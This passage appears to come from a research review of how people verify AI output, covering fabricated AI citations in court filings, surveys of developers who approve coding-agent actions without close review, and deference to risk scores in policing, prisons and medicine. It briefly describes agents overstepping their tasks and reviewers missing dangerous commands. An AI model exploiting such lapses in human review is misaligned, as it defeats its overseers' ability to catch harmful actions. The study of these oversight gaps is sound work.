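But the number of new cases per quarter has started to fall. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI models and tools.

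The latest figures will probably rise, because Charlotin finds some cases late. The database grew by 150 cases between October 10 and November 23, but by November 23 it had only 117 from the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. The fall between the first two quarters is less likely to disappear, since he has had longer to find those cases.

### Who files false citations

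Most of the people responsible were representing themselves. In April 2026, the database's 1,345 incidents involved 803 self-represented people, 509 lawyers (about 38%) and 16 judges, according to *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* In the United States, lawyers accounted for about 40% of 1,058 cases by June, according to UNC Law Library.

The number of these US cases involving lawyers has grown rapidly. Pfefferkorn's *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* found 114 from June 2023 to early October 2025. Eight months later, the database had about 420 (40% of 1,058), roughly 300 more, although some of those may be older cases that Charlotin found later.

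Lawyers appear to account for a smaller share of cases in the United Kingdom. Lee's (2026) *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* classifies 64% of its 100 entries as involving people without lawyers, 18% as involving lawyers and the rest as mixed or unclear. The tracker includes suspected and disputed cases, and Lee warns that the figures do not show which group makes more errors. Almost half of the entries come from employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal.

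Liu and colleagues point out that people without lawyers often can't afford the commercial databases that would let them check a citation. Some also don't know that AI can invent cases. An invented citation is therefore weaker evidence of carelessness in their filings than in a lawyer's.

Pfefferkorn identified 129 firms and government offices in her 114 US cases. Solo practices made up 50% of them, and firms with 2 to 25 lawyers another 40%. Small firms make up much of the profession, so these shares don't show that their lawyers check less carefully. Lawyers in small firms may also handle more court cases, have fewer colleagues to review a draft, or use general chatbots instead of costly legal tools.

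Only 34 of the cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT was involved in 18 of them, Westlaw's tools in 6 and Lexis's in 3. These counts can't show which tool is most likely to mislead lawyers without data on how much lawyers use each one.

Some people may use AI without intending to. According to a Guardian report quoted in the blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), a senior English prosecutor cited a nonexistent case in the High Court in 2026. The reference reportedly came from an AI answer shown during an internet search. Someone who believes they are using an ordinary search engine has less reason to suspect that a case is invented.

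### Errors at large firms

Large firms sometimes fail to check AI-assisted work, even though they have more people and better databases. In a California insurance dispute in 2025, a lawyer at the firm Ellis George used several AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief. He sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates, which has more than 1,000 lawyers, and they used the material in the brief. Nobody at either firm checked the citations before filing.

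Michael Wilner, a retired judge overseeing part of the case, could not find two of the cited cases and asked about them. The lawyers filed a corrected version that removed those two but still contained other AI errors. He ordered the firms to pay about $31,000. About 9 of the 27 citations were wrong in some way, and Wilner found that at least two of the cited cases did not exist. NexLaw (2024), a legal software company, overstated this in a page it updated in 2026, saying that AI had fabricated nearly a third of the citations.

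Wilner wrote that the brief had initially persuaded, or at least intrigued, him and that he had nearly included the false material in an order. Each stage seems to have relied on the one before, though the two firms could have divided the checking. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) reports that similar failures have continued at prominent firms, as recently as April 2026.

Last-minute work also weakens review by co-signing lawyers. In a Delaware case, a judge found three lawyers at fault for invented authorities in a brief but fined only two. The third, a local lawyer, signed the brief but apparently gave it little scrutiny. He said he had received it at the last minute, according to Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*.

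### Errors in judges' orders

Courts can pass on false material too. In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors in them. Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case contained false quotations and misstated the outcomes of other cases. Judge Henry Wingate's order in a dispute over a Mississippi law on diversity programs named people who were not parties to the case.

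In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley published in October 2025, both judges attributed the errors to AI tools. An intern in Neals's office had used ChatGPT for legal research, and a law clerk in Wingate's had used Perplexity to help draft the order. Both judges said the documents had gone out before their usual review was complete. If so, the cases show that review can be skipped, not that the judges read the errors and missed them.

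In a Georgia divorce case, by contrast, the false citations came from a lawyer. The trial judge didn't catch them and signed an order, apparently prepared by the husband's lawyer, that relied on two nonexistent cases. The wife's appeal brought the false cases to light, and in June 2025 an appeals court canceled the order and fined the lawyer $2,500.

### Who catches the errors, and what courts do

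As these cases show, opponents and court staff often do the checking that the filer skipped. Liu and colleagues cite several decisions in which judges said that courts and opposing lawyers were badly placed to do it. Checking an invented case can take longer than checking a real one because the searcher has to rule out a typing error or a gap in the database.

Some judges now expect lawyers to catch the other side's errors. In at least two cases, judges denied legal fees or other relief to lawyers who had not pointed out their opponents' false citations, according to an ABA Journal report quoted by Currier. In June 2026 a judge removed lawyers from a case after finding that both sides had used AI (Amir 2026, *Judge kicks lawyers off cases are finding out both were using AI*). If both sides rely on similar tools, they are less likely to catch each other's errors.

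Opponents who find the errors may recover their costs. A New York judge ended a case in the other side's favor because of one lawyer's false citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. In Florida, an appeals court found at least 46 hallucinations in one lawyer's filings, fined him and referred him to the state bar, according to Law360's *Fla. Attorney Fined, Referred To Bar For Unapologetic AI Use*.

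Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 recent cases and found that the seriousness of the error sets a starting point for the penalty, but delay, concealment and attempts to blame others often affect its final severity. Penalties are therefore a poor measure of how carefully lawyers checked the text, since a lawyer who quickly admits to citing ten invented cases may receive a lighter penalty than one who defends a single invented case for months.

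Lawyers who are warned about a specific error do not always check their work properly. One lawyer who learned that the quotations in his filing did not exist removed the quotation marks but did not correct his account of the cases. According to Brinsa, in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, the lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, and the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Masnick reported in June 2026 that lawyers for an American anti-pornography group filed a corrected brief that contained more fake cases.

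In May 2026 Florida's supreme court began requiring filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are cited accurately. *Commit or Abstain?* reports that California's state bar and Texas have proposed similar duties. These rules make responsibility clearer, but lawyers already had a duty not to mislead courts. A signed verification would catch errors only if it led filers to open the cases they cite.

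### Why court records give no error rate

The number of court cases with false AI material depends on four things:

D = N × e × m × c

D is the number of documented cases, and N is the number of cases in which someone filed an AI-assisted document. Of those N cases, e is the share in which the AI's draft contained false material. Of those errors, m is the share that the filer missed, and c is the share of the missed errors that somebody later caught and a court recorded. Charlotin's database gives an estimate of D, but the other four quantities are unknown.

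*AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, by the legal software company Clio, nevertheless estimates a rate of about one in 41,000 by comparing more than 955 documented US cases with the roughly 40 million cases filed since January 2023. Clio acknowledges that the count covers only the errors that somebody caught. The 40 million also include cases in which nobody used AI or cited any law, so the rate is a poor measure of how often AI-assisted documents contain false citations.

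Reasonable assumptions about the unknown quantities can give answers that differ by a factor of 50. If people used AI in 5% of the 40 million cases and courts recorded one in ten of the errors that reached them, about 0.5% of AI-assisted cases would have contained false material. If people used AI in half of the cases and courts recorded half of the errors, the share would be about 0.01%.

Even a reliable figure for that share would not show how well lawyers check AI drafts. A share of 0.5% could mean that 1% of drafts contained false material and lawyers missed it in half of them, or that 10% did and lawyers missed it in one-twentieth. In the first case, lawyers would miss errors as often as the professionals in many experiments with planted errors, while in the second they would be much more careful.

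The number of cases grew rapidly up to early 2026, possibly because more people were using AI for legal work. People may also have become more careless, perhaps because the tools had usually been right. The repeated errors after warnings are consistent with carelessness, but these individual cases don't show that carelessness is increasing.

The third possibility is better detection, which has direct evidence behind it. Nobody kept a systematic public list before Charlotin started his. Opponents now have a financial reason to search for false citations, and a group of lawyers looks for other lawyers' AI errors and posts them online, according to a news report that Currier also quotes. These efforts would raise the count even if the number of false filings stayed the same.

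The recent fall in quarterly cases is unlikely to come from people using AI less. Better models could explain it, as Charlotin suggests, but Liu and colleagues found no steady improvement in ChatGPT's citations through late 2025. Both could be right if later models improved or if lawyers moved to tools that look up real cases. Filers may also be checking more because of the penalties, or errors may be shifting from invented cases to misrepresented ones, which opponents and judges are less likely to catch.

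The court records and drafting experiments don't show how many AI-drafted clauses or edits lawyers saw, or how many they used, so neither source gives a lawyers' acceptance rate to compare with the 30% for code completions. Charlotin's database, for example, doesn't distinguish a lawyer who rejects nine of ten AI suggestions from one who rejects none if each files a single invented case.

An audit of all court filings, or a random sample of them, would give a much better estimate of how often false citations reach courts, because it wouldn't depend on what opponents and judges happen to notice. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) reports a similar audit of 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. It conservatively estimates that papers from 2025 contained 146,932 hallucinated citations, and finds that moderators and journals caught only a fraction of such errors.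 To work out how many errors lawyers missed, researchers would also need to know which filings involved AI and what the drafts contained.

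## Surveys: how much people say they check

Surveys can ask about checking that leaves no trace in usage logs or court records. But most people know which answer sounds more responsible.

### Developers who check code but not actions

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers, all of whom used coding agents. They first recruited through social media posts and referrals, mainly on LinkedIn. They then used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, to reach developers outside North America.

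The researchers received 583 submissions and kept about a third. They rejected 122 for reasons such as failed attention checks and duplicate answers, and another 251 because the person took less than 13 minutes over a survey designed to take 20 to 30. They removed seven more after manual review, including one with an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which suggests a chatbot wrote it.

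About half of the developers (52%) said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. The survey also covered how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Reviewing actions matters because developers can't tell from the finished code that an agent opened a password file or sent data to an outside service.

Of the careful code reviewers, 61% (64 of 105) often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% (65 of 97) of the other developers. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate is imprecise. The careful reviewers' odds of doing this could plausibly be from 59% lower to 42% higher than the others'.

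"At least one type" is also an easy threshold to meet. The shares for single types ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or connected tools. If the seven habits were unrelated and each had a rate of only 21%, then 81% of developers would have at least one. The actual share across the whole sample was 64%, which suggests that some developers let many types of action through unchecked and others let none through.

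Some reviewing habits did carry over. Developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in each file, were less likely to approve four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands, without a close look. Wu and colleagues point out that skipping a close look can be reasonable when an action is familiar and low-risk.

Developers who knew about the risks were more likely to often approve actions without close review. Of those who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often did this for at least one type of action, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The odds were still about 2.8 times as high (95% interval 1.3 to 5.8) after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more actions.

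Wu and colleagues suggest that these developers may watch the agent work instead of studying its requests, or may have stopped noticing requests after seeing so many. They did not test either explanation. They surveyed people only once, so they can't tell whether people learned of the incidents before or after forming their approval habits. Some may have learned about the risks because their own loose approvals caused a problem.

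### Reading permission requests

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of those 107, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

Later in the same survey, 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, so at least 22% of respondents claimed close attention without saying they read requests carefully. They may have meant that they look at one part of a request, since 32% said they checked which file it named. The gap also shows how much a question's wording can change how careful people appear.

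In the survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood what agents do, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The difference may be partly because the two groups were different people, but interviewees also had to explain themselves, which makes it harder to give a confident answer.

People said they paid more attention when the risk was higher. In the survey, 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully, and 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data. But 34% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said that after many similar requests, "I stopped caring". Another, who had three hours to deliver a piece of work, said they read nothing and shipped the code once it passed a test.

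### Confidence in the AI and in oneself

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people in many occupations who used generative AI at work at least once a week. The researchers, from Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University, collected 936 examples of tasks for which respondents had used it.

For each example, participants reported whether they had thought critically (yes or no). They rated how AI had changed the effort of six mental activities, from recalling facts to judging quality, on a scale from "much less effort" to "much more effort". They also rated their confidence in doing the task without AI, in the AI's ability to do it, and in their own ability to evaluate the result.

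Participants reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples. They were less likely to report it when they had more confidence in the AI, and more likely when they had more confidence in themselves. Participants with more confidence in the AI also reported less effort, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more effort, particularly in evaluating and applying the AI's answers.

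The survey can't show that confidence in AI causes people to think less. People may be confident in AI on tasks it does well, where less scrutiny is sensible. People who know a subject may think more critically because they can see what needs checking. Still, the link with confidence in AI matches Shaw and Nave's finding that people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow a chatbot's wrong answers.

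The 59% includes more than checking, because critical thinking also covered setting goals and improving prompts. In their written answers, 114 of the 319 participants (36%) described comparing AI output with outside sources, and 23 (7%) described checking the sources the AI cited. Others may have done either without mentioning it. Before answering, participants saw examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code, which may have helped them remember their own checks or encouraged them to claim checks they hadn't made.

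### Checking by the general public

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 American adults, conducted for Google and the Ad Council, a nonprofit that produces public-service advertising. The sample matched the US population on age, gender, race, region and income. Of the respondents, 46% used generative AI for work. They answered in May 2025, so their answers describe experience with older models.

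Survey respondents answered an open-ended question about whether they checked AI results and, if so, why and how. Of the 890 who gave a usable answer, 75% said they checked at least sometimes, including 13% who said they always did. Another 24% said they checked rarely or never.

Many of those who checked said they distrusted AI, had seen it make mistakes or would be embarrassed to pass on an error. Those who didn't check said their tasks were unimportant, the AI was usually right or checking defeated the purpose. "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step", one wrote. Some had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the tool. Microsoft Research likewise says its survey work suggests people may review output less critically when they consider a task low-stakes.

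Only 25% of those who answered mentioned comparing the output with another source. Another 11% said they checked when something looked suspicious or contradicted what they knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that checking when something looks wrong may fail if the only errors are hard to spot. If three of ten errors look odd, someone who checks only what looks odd will miss the other seven, even though she can truthfully say that she checks.

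### Trust and review capacity in software teams

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* drew 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 included an answer about trust in AI output.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
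| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI | 0.5% |

*Trust in AI output among respondents to Stack Overflow's 2026 survey.*

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, adds up four of these answers to report that 87% have some trust in AI output, up from 31% a year earlier. The comparison is misleading because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2025* offered a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", and 33% trusted the accuracy of AI output while 46% distrusted it. A developer who trusts only what she can verify might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025, but counts as trusting in 2026.

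The most popular answer also doesn't show how often people verify. In a 2026 survey of more than 1,100 developers by Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's history).

Lack of time may explain part of that gap. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the software publication LeadDev. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey. Of the respondents, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and half said each developer was opening at least 25% more pull requests than before AI.

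Even so, 82% said that developers manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before merging it. The review was often shallow, since 58% said they understood the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that it ran and passed tests. Only 22% said their organization tracked defects that reached users, so many of these teams have no direct measure of what their reviews miss.

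CodeRabbit benefits if companies believe that human reviewers can't keep up, but Wu and colleagues, whose survey had no such sponsor, found similar problems. 69% of their respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep pace with the code agents produce, and half said they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

### Reported checking and observed behavior

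Survey answers and observed behavior differ most on permission requests. If 48% of Anthropic's paid testers had read every request carefully and recognized the danger, the testers as a group would have caught at least 48% of the dangerous commands, but they caught 13.6%. They may have been less careful than the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed, or may have read the commands without seeing the danger. In March 2026 Anthropic put the approval rate in real use at 93%, and in August at 97%. These rates are weaker evidence against the survey answers, because careful readers would also approve harmless requests.

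An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, points to a similar gap between wanting control and using it. In a simulated day of work, 113 people supervised an agent that sometimes overstepped its task. When they could set rules in advance, they mostly chose to have the agent ask them each time. Yet people explicitly approved most of the actions that overstepped the task.

Code review shows a mismatch too. The 82% in LeadDev's survey is hard to reconcile with Duma and colleagues' finding that 61% of agents' pull requests in popular open-source projects had no recorded review. This mismatch is less certain, because companies may have stricter rules than open-source projects, and a developer can read code without leaving a comment. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites industry data showing that merges without any review rose by 31.3%, but notes that the companies behind such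 figures sell to this market.

Surveys and behavior agree better on what makes people check less. A third of practitioners admit they have grown less careful, and in Anthropic's test, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after many prompts. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers say they watch agents and step in when needed, and in Claude Code's logs, experienced users interrupt more often. People also say they look harder at risky actions, and in open-source projects, changes to tests go unreviewed more often than bug fixes.

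Even honest reports of frequent checking are compatible with a high miss rate. Let s be the share of AI output that people check, and d the share of errors they catch when they do. If errors are spread evenly and nobody catches those in unchecked output, then

miss rate = 1 − sd

In most of these surveys, people report something close to s, the share of AI output they check. Experiments in which everyone must review the output measure d, the share of errors that reviewers catch. Doctors in the study by Biro and colleagues had to review every draft reply and caught about a third of the errors. A team that checked 80% of its AI output with the same success would catch 27% of errors and miss 73%.

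### Flattering answers, self-selected samples and the meaning of "review"

People tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are, especially when carelessness could reflect badly on their work. They are therefore more believable when they admit to carelessness than when they claim to be careful, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share who have become less careful is probably higher than 34%. Anonymity reduces the pressure to give a flattering answer, but people can still misjudge themselves, as did the programmers in METR's trial who thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

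Most of the samples were also self-selected. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) cautions that Stack Overflow's respondents may not represent developers worldwide. Salerno and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, which may have attracted people with strong views on permissions. Wu and colleagues left out developers who had given up on agents. They also removed people who rushed through the questionnaire. Some of those people may also rush through permission requests, and excluding them would make developers look more careful than they are.

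The surveys also asked about different things.

| Survey | What people reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| LeadDev, in Kerner | Developers manually review most or all AI code before merging | 82% |
| Kelley and colleagues | Check AI output at least sometimes | 75% |
| Salerno and colleagues | Pay close attention to permissions | 70% |
| Lee and colleagues | Thought critically during a particular task | 59% of tasks |
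| Wu and colleagues | Carefully review most or all generated code | 52% |
| Sonar | Always verify AI code before committing | 48% |
| Salerno and colleagues | Read permission requests carefully | 48% |
| Kelley and colleagues | Always check AI output | 13% |

*Reported checking in surveys of AI users.*

A developer who skims every change, runs the tests and merges could truthfully say she manually reviews all AI code, but not that she reviews it carefully. LeadDev's respondents were also describing developers in general, and a manager may not know how closely the team reads the code.

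Researchers could reduce these problems by asking people about the last few suggestions they accepted and comparing the answers with the same people's logs. None of these surveys did this, so it is unclear how much of the gap between reported and observed checking comes from exaggeration and how much comes from comparing different people doing different work.

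## Comparison with deference to risk scores

Public agencies and hospitals used computer recommendations well before generative AI became common, so older studies show how often people follow them. Much of this evidence concerns risk scores, the numbers or categories that statistical tools produce to estimate how likely an outcome is, such as a new attack by a violent partner.

### How a score reaches an official

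When a woman reports violence by a current or former partner, police in most of Spain use a program called VioGén to estimate the risk of further attacks. An officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or absent, according to *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) by Eticas, an organization that audits algorithms. The program adds up the weights of the indicators that are present and converts the total into one of five levels, from "unappreciated" to "extreme". The level determines which protection measures the police provide.

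In VioGén, officers can raise the risk level but cannot lower it. Every override therefore means that an officer thinks the woman is in more danger than the program estimated. An officer who thinks the level is too high has to leave it unchanged, and the acceptance statistics include those cases.

Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi, which estimates five risks, including violent reoffending. Staff normally assess each prisoner every six months. A short version with 10 items rates risk as high or low, and a full version with 43 items rates it as high, medium or low. About 750 people work with the tool, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. About 100 of them are "validators", who decide whether the risk level fits the information their colleagues entered.

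The result then goes into a report to the judge who decides on parole, according to Pascual's *RisCanvi* (2021), an article in the Spanish newspaper El País. A judge can disagree with the report without changing the score. Prison staff can accept a high score and still favor release, perhaps with a shorter leave or an electronic tag. The share of scores that staff leave unchanged therefore measures how often they agree with the estimate, not how often the final decision follows it.

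### How often people override

Police keep the risk level VioGén assigns in about 95% of cases. Eticas took this figure from a 2014 study, and The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that Spanish officials gave the same figure a decade later. In another passage, Eticas describes it as the share of officers who did not alter the score, which is a different claim because a few cautious officers could account for most of the changes. The figure predates the major overhaul of the program that the government announced in January 2025, according to The New York Times's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

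Jordi Camps, the official in charge of prison rehabilitation programs, told AlgorithmWatch that RisCanvi's result matched the validators' decision in at least 95% of cases. He told Pascual that staff changed the result in only 1% of cases. The two statements are compatible, but both depend on his word, not on published statistics.

Staff may have good reasons to change so few scores. They supply many of the answers themselves, so the score already reflects some of their judgment. An officer who believes a woman is in great danger may mark doubtful indicators as present and then not need to raise the score. People may also have little to add to the program's estimate. Carlos Castillo, a computer scientist who has studied RisCanvi, told Pascual that people who receive the same 43 items predict reoffending about as well as the program does.

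Eticas interprets the 95% less charitably, as a sign that officers let the program decide for them. It cites research suggesting that they relied on the score more when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload, which suggests that they checked each score less carefully. But the program may also have suited the cases that came in during the pandemic better, and the audit does not give override rates for before and during the pandemic.

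In many places, American judges see a risk assessment when deciding whether to release a defendant before trial. They have departed from the recommendations more often than supporters of these tools expected. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) summarizes the research. Supporters expected a sharp and lasting fall in the number of people in jail, but some studies found no effect and others found a smaller one than hoped. Researchers attribute this largely to wide differences in how closely judges follow the recommendations.

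A high override rate can be as hard to interpret as a high acceptance rate. Hundreds of American hospitals used a program that warned doctors about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers did, they found that about 88% of its alerts were false, according to *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of research on AI and doctors' reasoning.

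Suppose doctors receive 1,000 such alerts, 120 of them real, and dismiss 880. They act on all 120 real alerts if they can tell perfectly which are real, but on only about 14 if they dismiss alerts at random. Their override rate is 88% either way. The program also missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, which an override rate doesn't count because they produced no alert.

### Hotline workers with mistaken scores

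A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers observe how workers at the county's child-welfare hotline treated incorrect risk scores. These workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20 based on the risk that the authorities will later remove a child from the home or receive another report about the child.

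If the estimated risk of removal was 18 or higher, the tool labeled the case a "mandatory screen-in". Workers could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

The fault caused the tool to read some of a family's records as zeros, so some of the scores it displayed were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had seen. They analyzed 11,802 reports, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate.

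Workers investigated 66% of the cases with a "mandatory" label, an override rate of 34%. They investigated 57% of the cases given that label by mistake, an override rate of 43%. The 66% includes the mistakenly labeled cases, so the gap in investigation rates between correctly and mistakenly labeled cases must be more than 9 percentage points. If a fifth of the labels were mistaken, for instance, workers would have investigated about 68% of the correctly labeled cases, a gap of about 11 points.

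The 57% is not the share of mistaken labels that misled workers, because workers investigated about 45% of all reports and would have investigated some of the mislabeled ones without any score. A family whose true score was just below the threshold might also have needed a visit.

Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those the tool had underestimated and around 30% of the others. They investigated cases that should have had a "mandatory" label at about the same rate whatever the displayed score, even when it was more than 12 points too low. When scores were too high, workers mostly treated the cases like others with the same displayed score, except at the very top of the scale.

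Before the tool was introduced, workers investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for a "mandatory" label. Afterward they investigated 71%, so they had not simply ignored the tool.

De-Arteaga and colleagues offer two likely reasons workers resisted the errors. The workers knew what the caller had said and could look up the county's records, which still contained the correct information. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Newer employees who had always worked with a score might do worse, but the study did not compare the two groups.

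A "correct" score in this study is only what the tool would have displayed without the fault, which may differ from the child's real risk. But there is some evidence that the workers' judgment was sound. After investigating cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

### Radiologists with wrong suggestions

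Radiologists in a German-led experiment did much worse. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 mammograms using BI-RADS, a standard set of categories for breast images. For each mammogram, the radiologists also saw a category that supposedly came from an AI system. This category was correct for the first 10 mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

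| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Lowest possible discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | About 0 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 6 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 28 points |

*Average results from Dratsch and colleagues. The last column follows from the other two.*

The last column gives a minimum because the published averages don't show how often radiologists chose the suggested category when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave a wrong category to 80.2% of the mammograms with a wrong suggestion. If all of those answers matched the suggestion, they accepted wrong suggestions as often as right ones. They discriminated better than that if some of the answers were mistakes of their own.

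The fall from about 80% to 20% also overstates the harm wrong suggestions do compared with working alone. It compares mammograms that had right suggestions with mammograms that had wrong ones, and the right suggestions probably helped some radiologists reach answers they would otherwise have missed.

Sánchez points out that no patient's care depended on the answers and that the error rate was far higher than that of systems in clinical use. The tool made no errors at the start, which may have encouraged radiologists to trust it, though ordinary experience with a good product could do the same. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that wrong suggestions can mislead even very experienced radiologists, but it is not strong evidence of how often this happens in hospitals.

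A tool can also mislead by failing to flag a problem. In a study that Sánchez describes, 10 British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. Similarly, most of the doctors who checked AI-drafted replies to patients overlooked a child's emergency that the AI had missed.

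A tool that leads people into some errors can still improve their work overall. Sánchez reports that in a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists supported by AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

### Four points of comparison

| | Risk scores and diagnostic suggestions | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| How often people accept | Police keep 95% of VioGén levels; prison staff keep 95% to 99% of RisCanvi levels; hotline workers investigate 66% of "mandatory" cases | Programmers accept about 30% of code completions; Claude Code users accept 61% of plans and 97% of permission prompts |
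| Discrimination | More than 9 points for hotline workers; at least 0 to 28 points for radiologists | 13 points on reasoning puzzles; 16 points for students judging suggestions; 34 points for experts checking video scores |
| Change with exposure | About 95% for VioGén in both a 2014 study and a 2024 statement | Copilot acceptance rose from 29% to 34% within six months; testers' catch rate for dangerous commands fell from 17% to 5% |
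| Expertise | Very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong | Less active programmers and weaker support agents accepted more suggestions of all kinds |

*Acceptance and error detection with older tools and with generative AI.*

Acceptance rates vary more within each technology than between the two. Generative AI has both the lowest rate in the table and nearly the highest. A system whose recommendations people accept 95% of the time could be one that calculates risk scores or one that writes computer commands.

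The figures for how well people tell right suggestions from wrong ones also overlap between generative AI and risk scores. The tasks are too different for a useful ranking, but the figures provide no evidence that people are generally better at catching one technology's errors. With both, people usually accept right suggestions more often than wrong ones, though sometimes only slightly.

Evidence on exposure is weaker for the older tools. The VioGén figure seems to have been stable for a decade, but "about 95%" is too imprecise to rule out a change of a point or two. Even a rise from 95% to 96% would mean officers had cut their overrides by a fifth.

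Exposure can also affect how well people work without a tool. In four Polish centers, 19 experienced endoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4% of colonoscopies before the centers adopted AI, and in 22.4% of those performed without AI in the three months afterward, according to Sánchez. The procedures were not assigned at random, so differences in patients or season could explain some of the drop. If AI caused it, long use of a tool could leave people less able to catch its errors even when they try.

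People may also become less willing to accept recommendations. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on an algorithm after repeatedly seeing it make the same mistake, a reaction researchers call algorithm aversion. Feedback on each answer, together with payment, similarly led Shaw and Nave's participants to reject more of a chatbot's errors. The effect of exposure therefore probably depends on whether people find out about the errors. A police officer or a busy programmer may not find out, and so may see only a long series of apparently successful recommendations.

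The study of radiologists provides clearer evidence about expertise than most studies of generative AI, because novices and experts faced the same wrong suggestions. The three groups scored within three points of each other when the suggestions were right, and experience helped only when the suggestions were wrong. An employer who measured performance while the tool was working well could easily conclude that experience no longer mattered.

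*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, likewise reports that junior trainees and non-specialists more often agree with incorrect AI output. Less active programmers and weaker customer-support agents also have higher acceptance rates, which fits this pattern, but those rates include both good and bad suggestions.

### Why the comparison is limited

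A risk score is one input to a decision, while a draft can be the finished work. A hotline worker who accepts a score still has to consider the call, the family's history and the number of investigators available. A lawyer who accepts a draft brief accepts its arguments, facts and citations together. The lawyer can also keep part of the draft and rewrite the rest, which isn't possible with a risk level such as "medium". Retention measures, which are useful for text and code, therefore have no real equivalent for scores.

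Recommendations also differ in how hard they are to reject. VioGén's rules forbid officers to lower a score, and Allegheny County's workers needed a supervisor's approval to drop a "mandatory" case. Someone who rejects an AI draft has to write the text or ask for another version, which may take hours. A programmer can dismiss a code completion by continuing to type.

Responsibility for errors differs too. Eticas found it unclear whether the officer or the system is responsible for the level of protection a woman receives. An officer who leaves a low score in place can blame the program if an attack follows, while raising the score uses scarce police time. But courts hold lawyers responsible for what they file, even if a chatbot wrote it. This should make lawyers more willing to reject suggestions, other things being equal.

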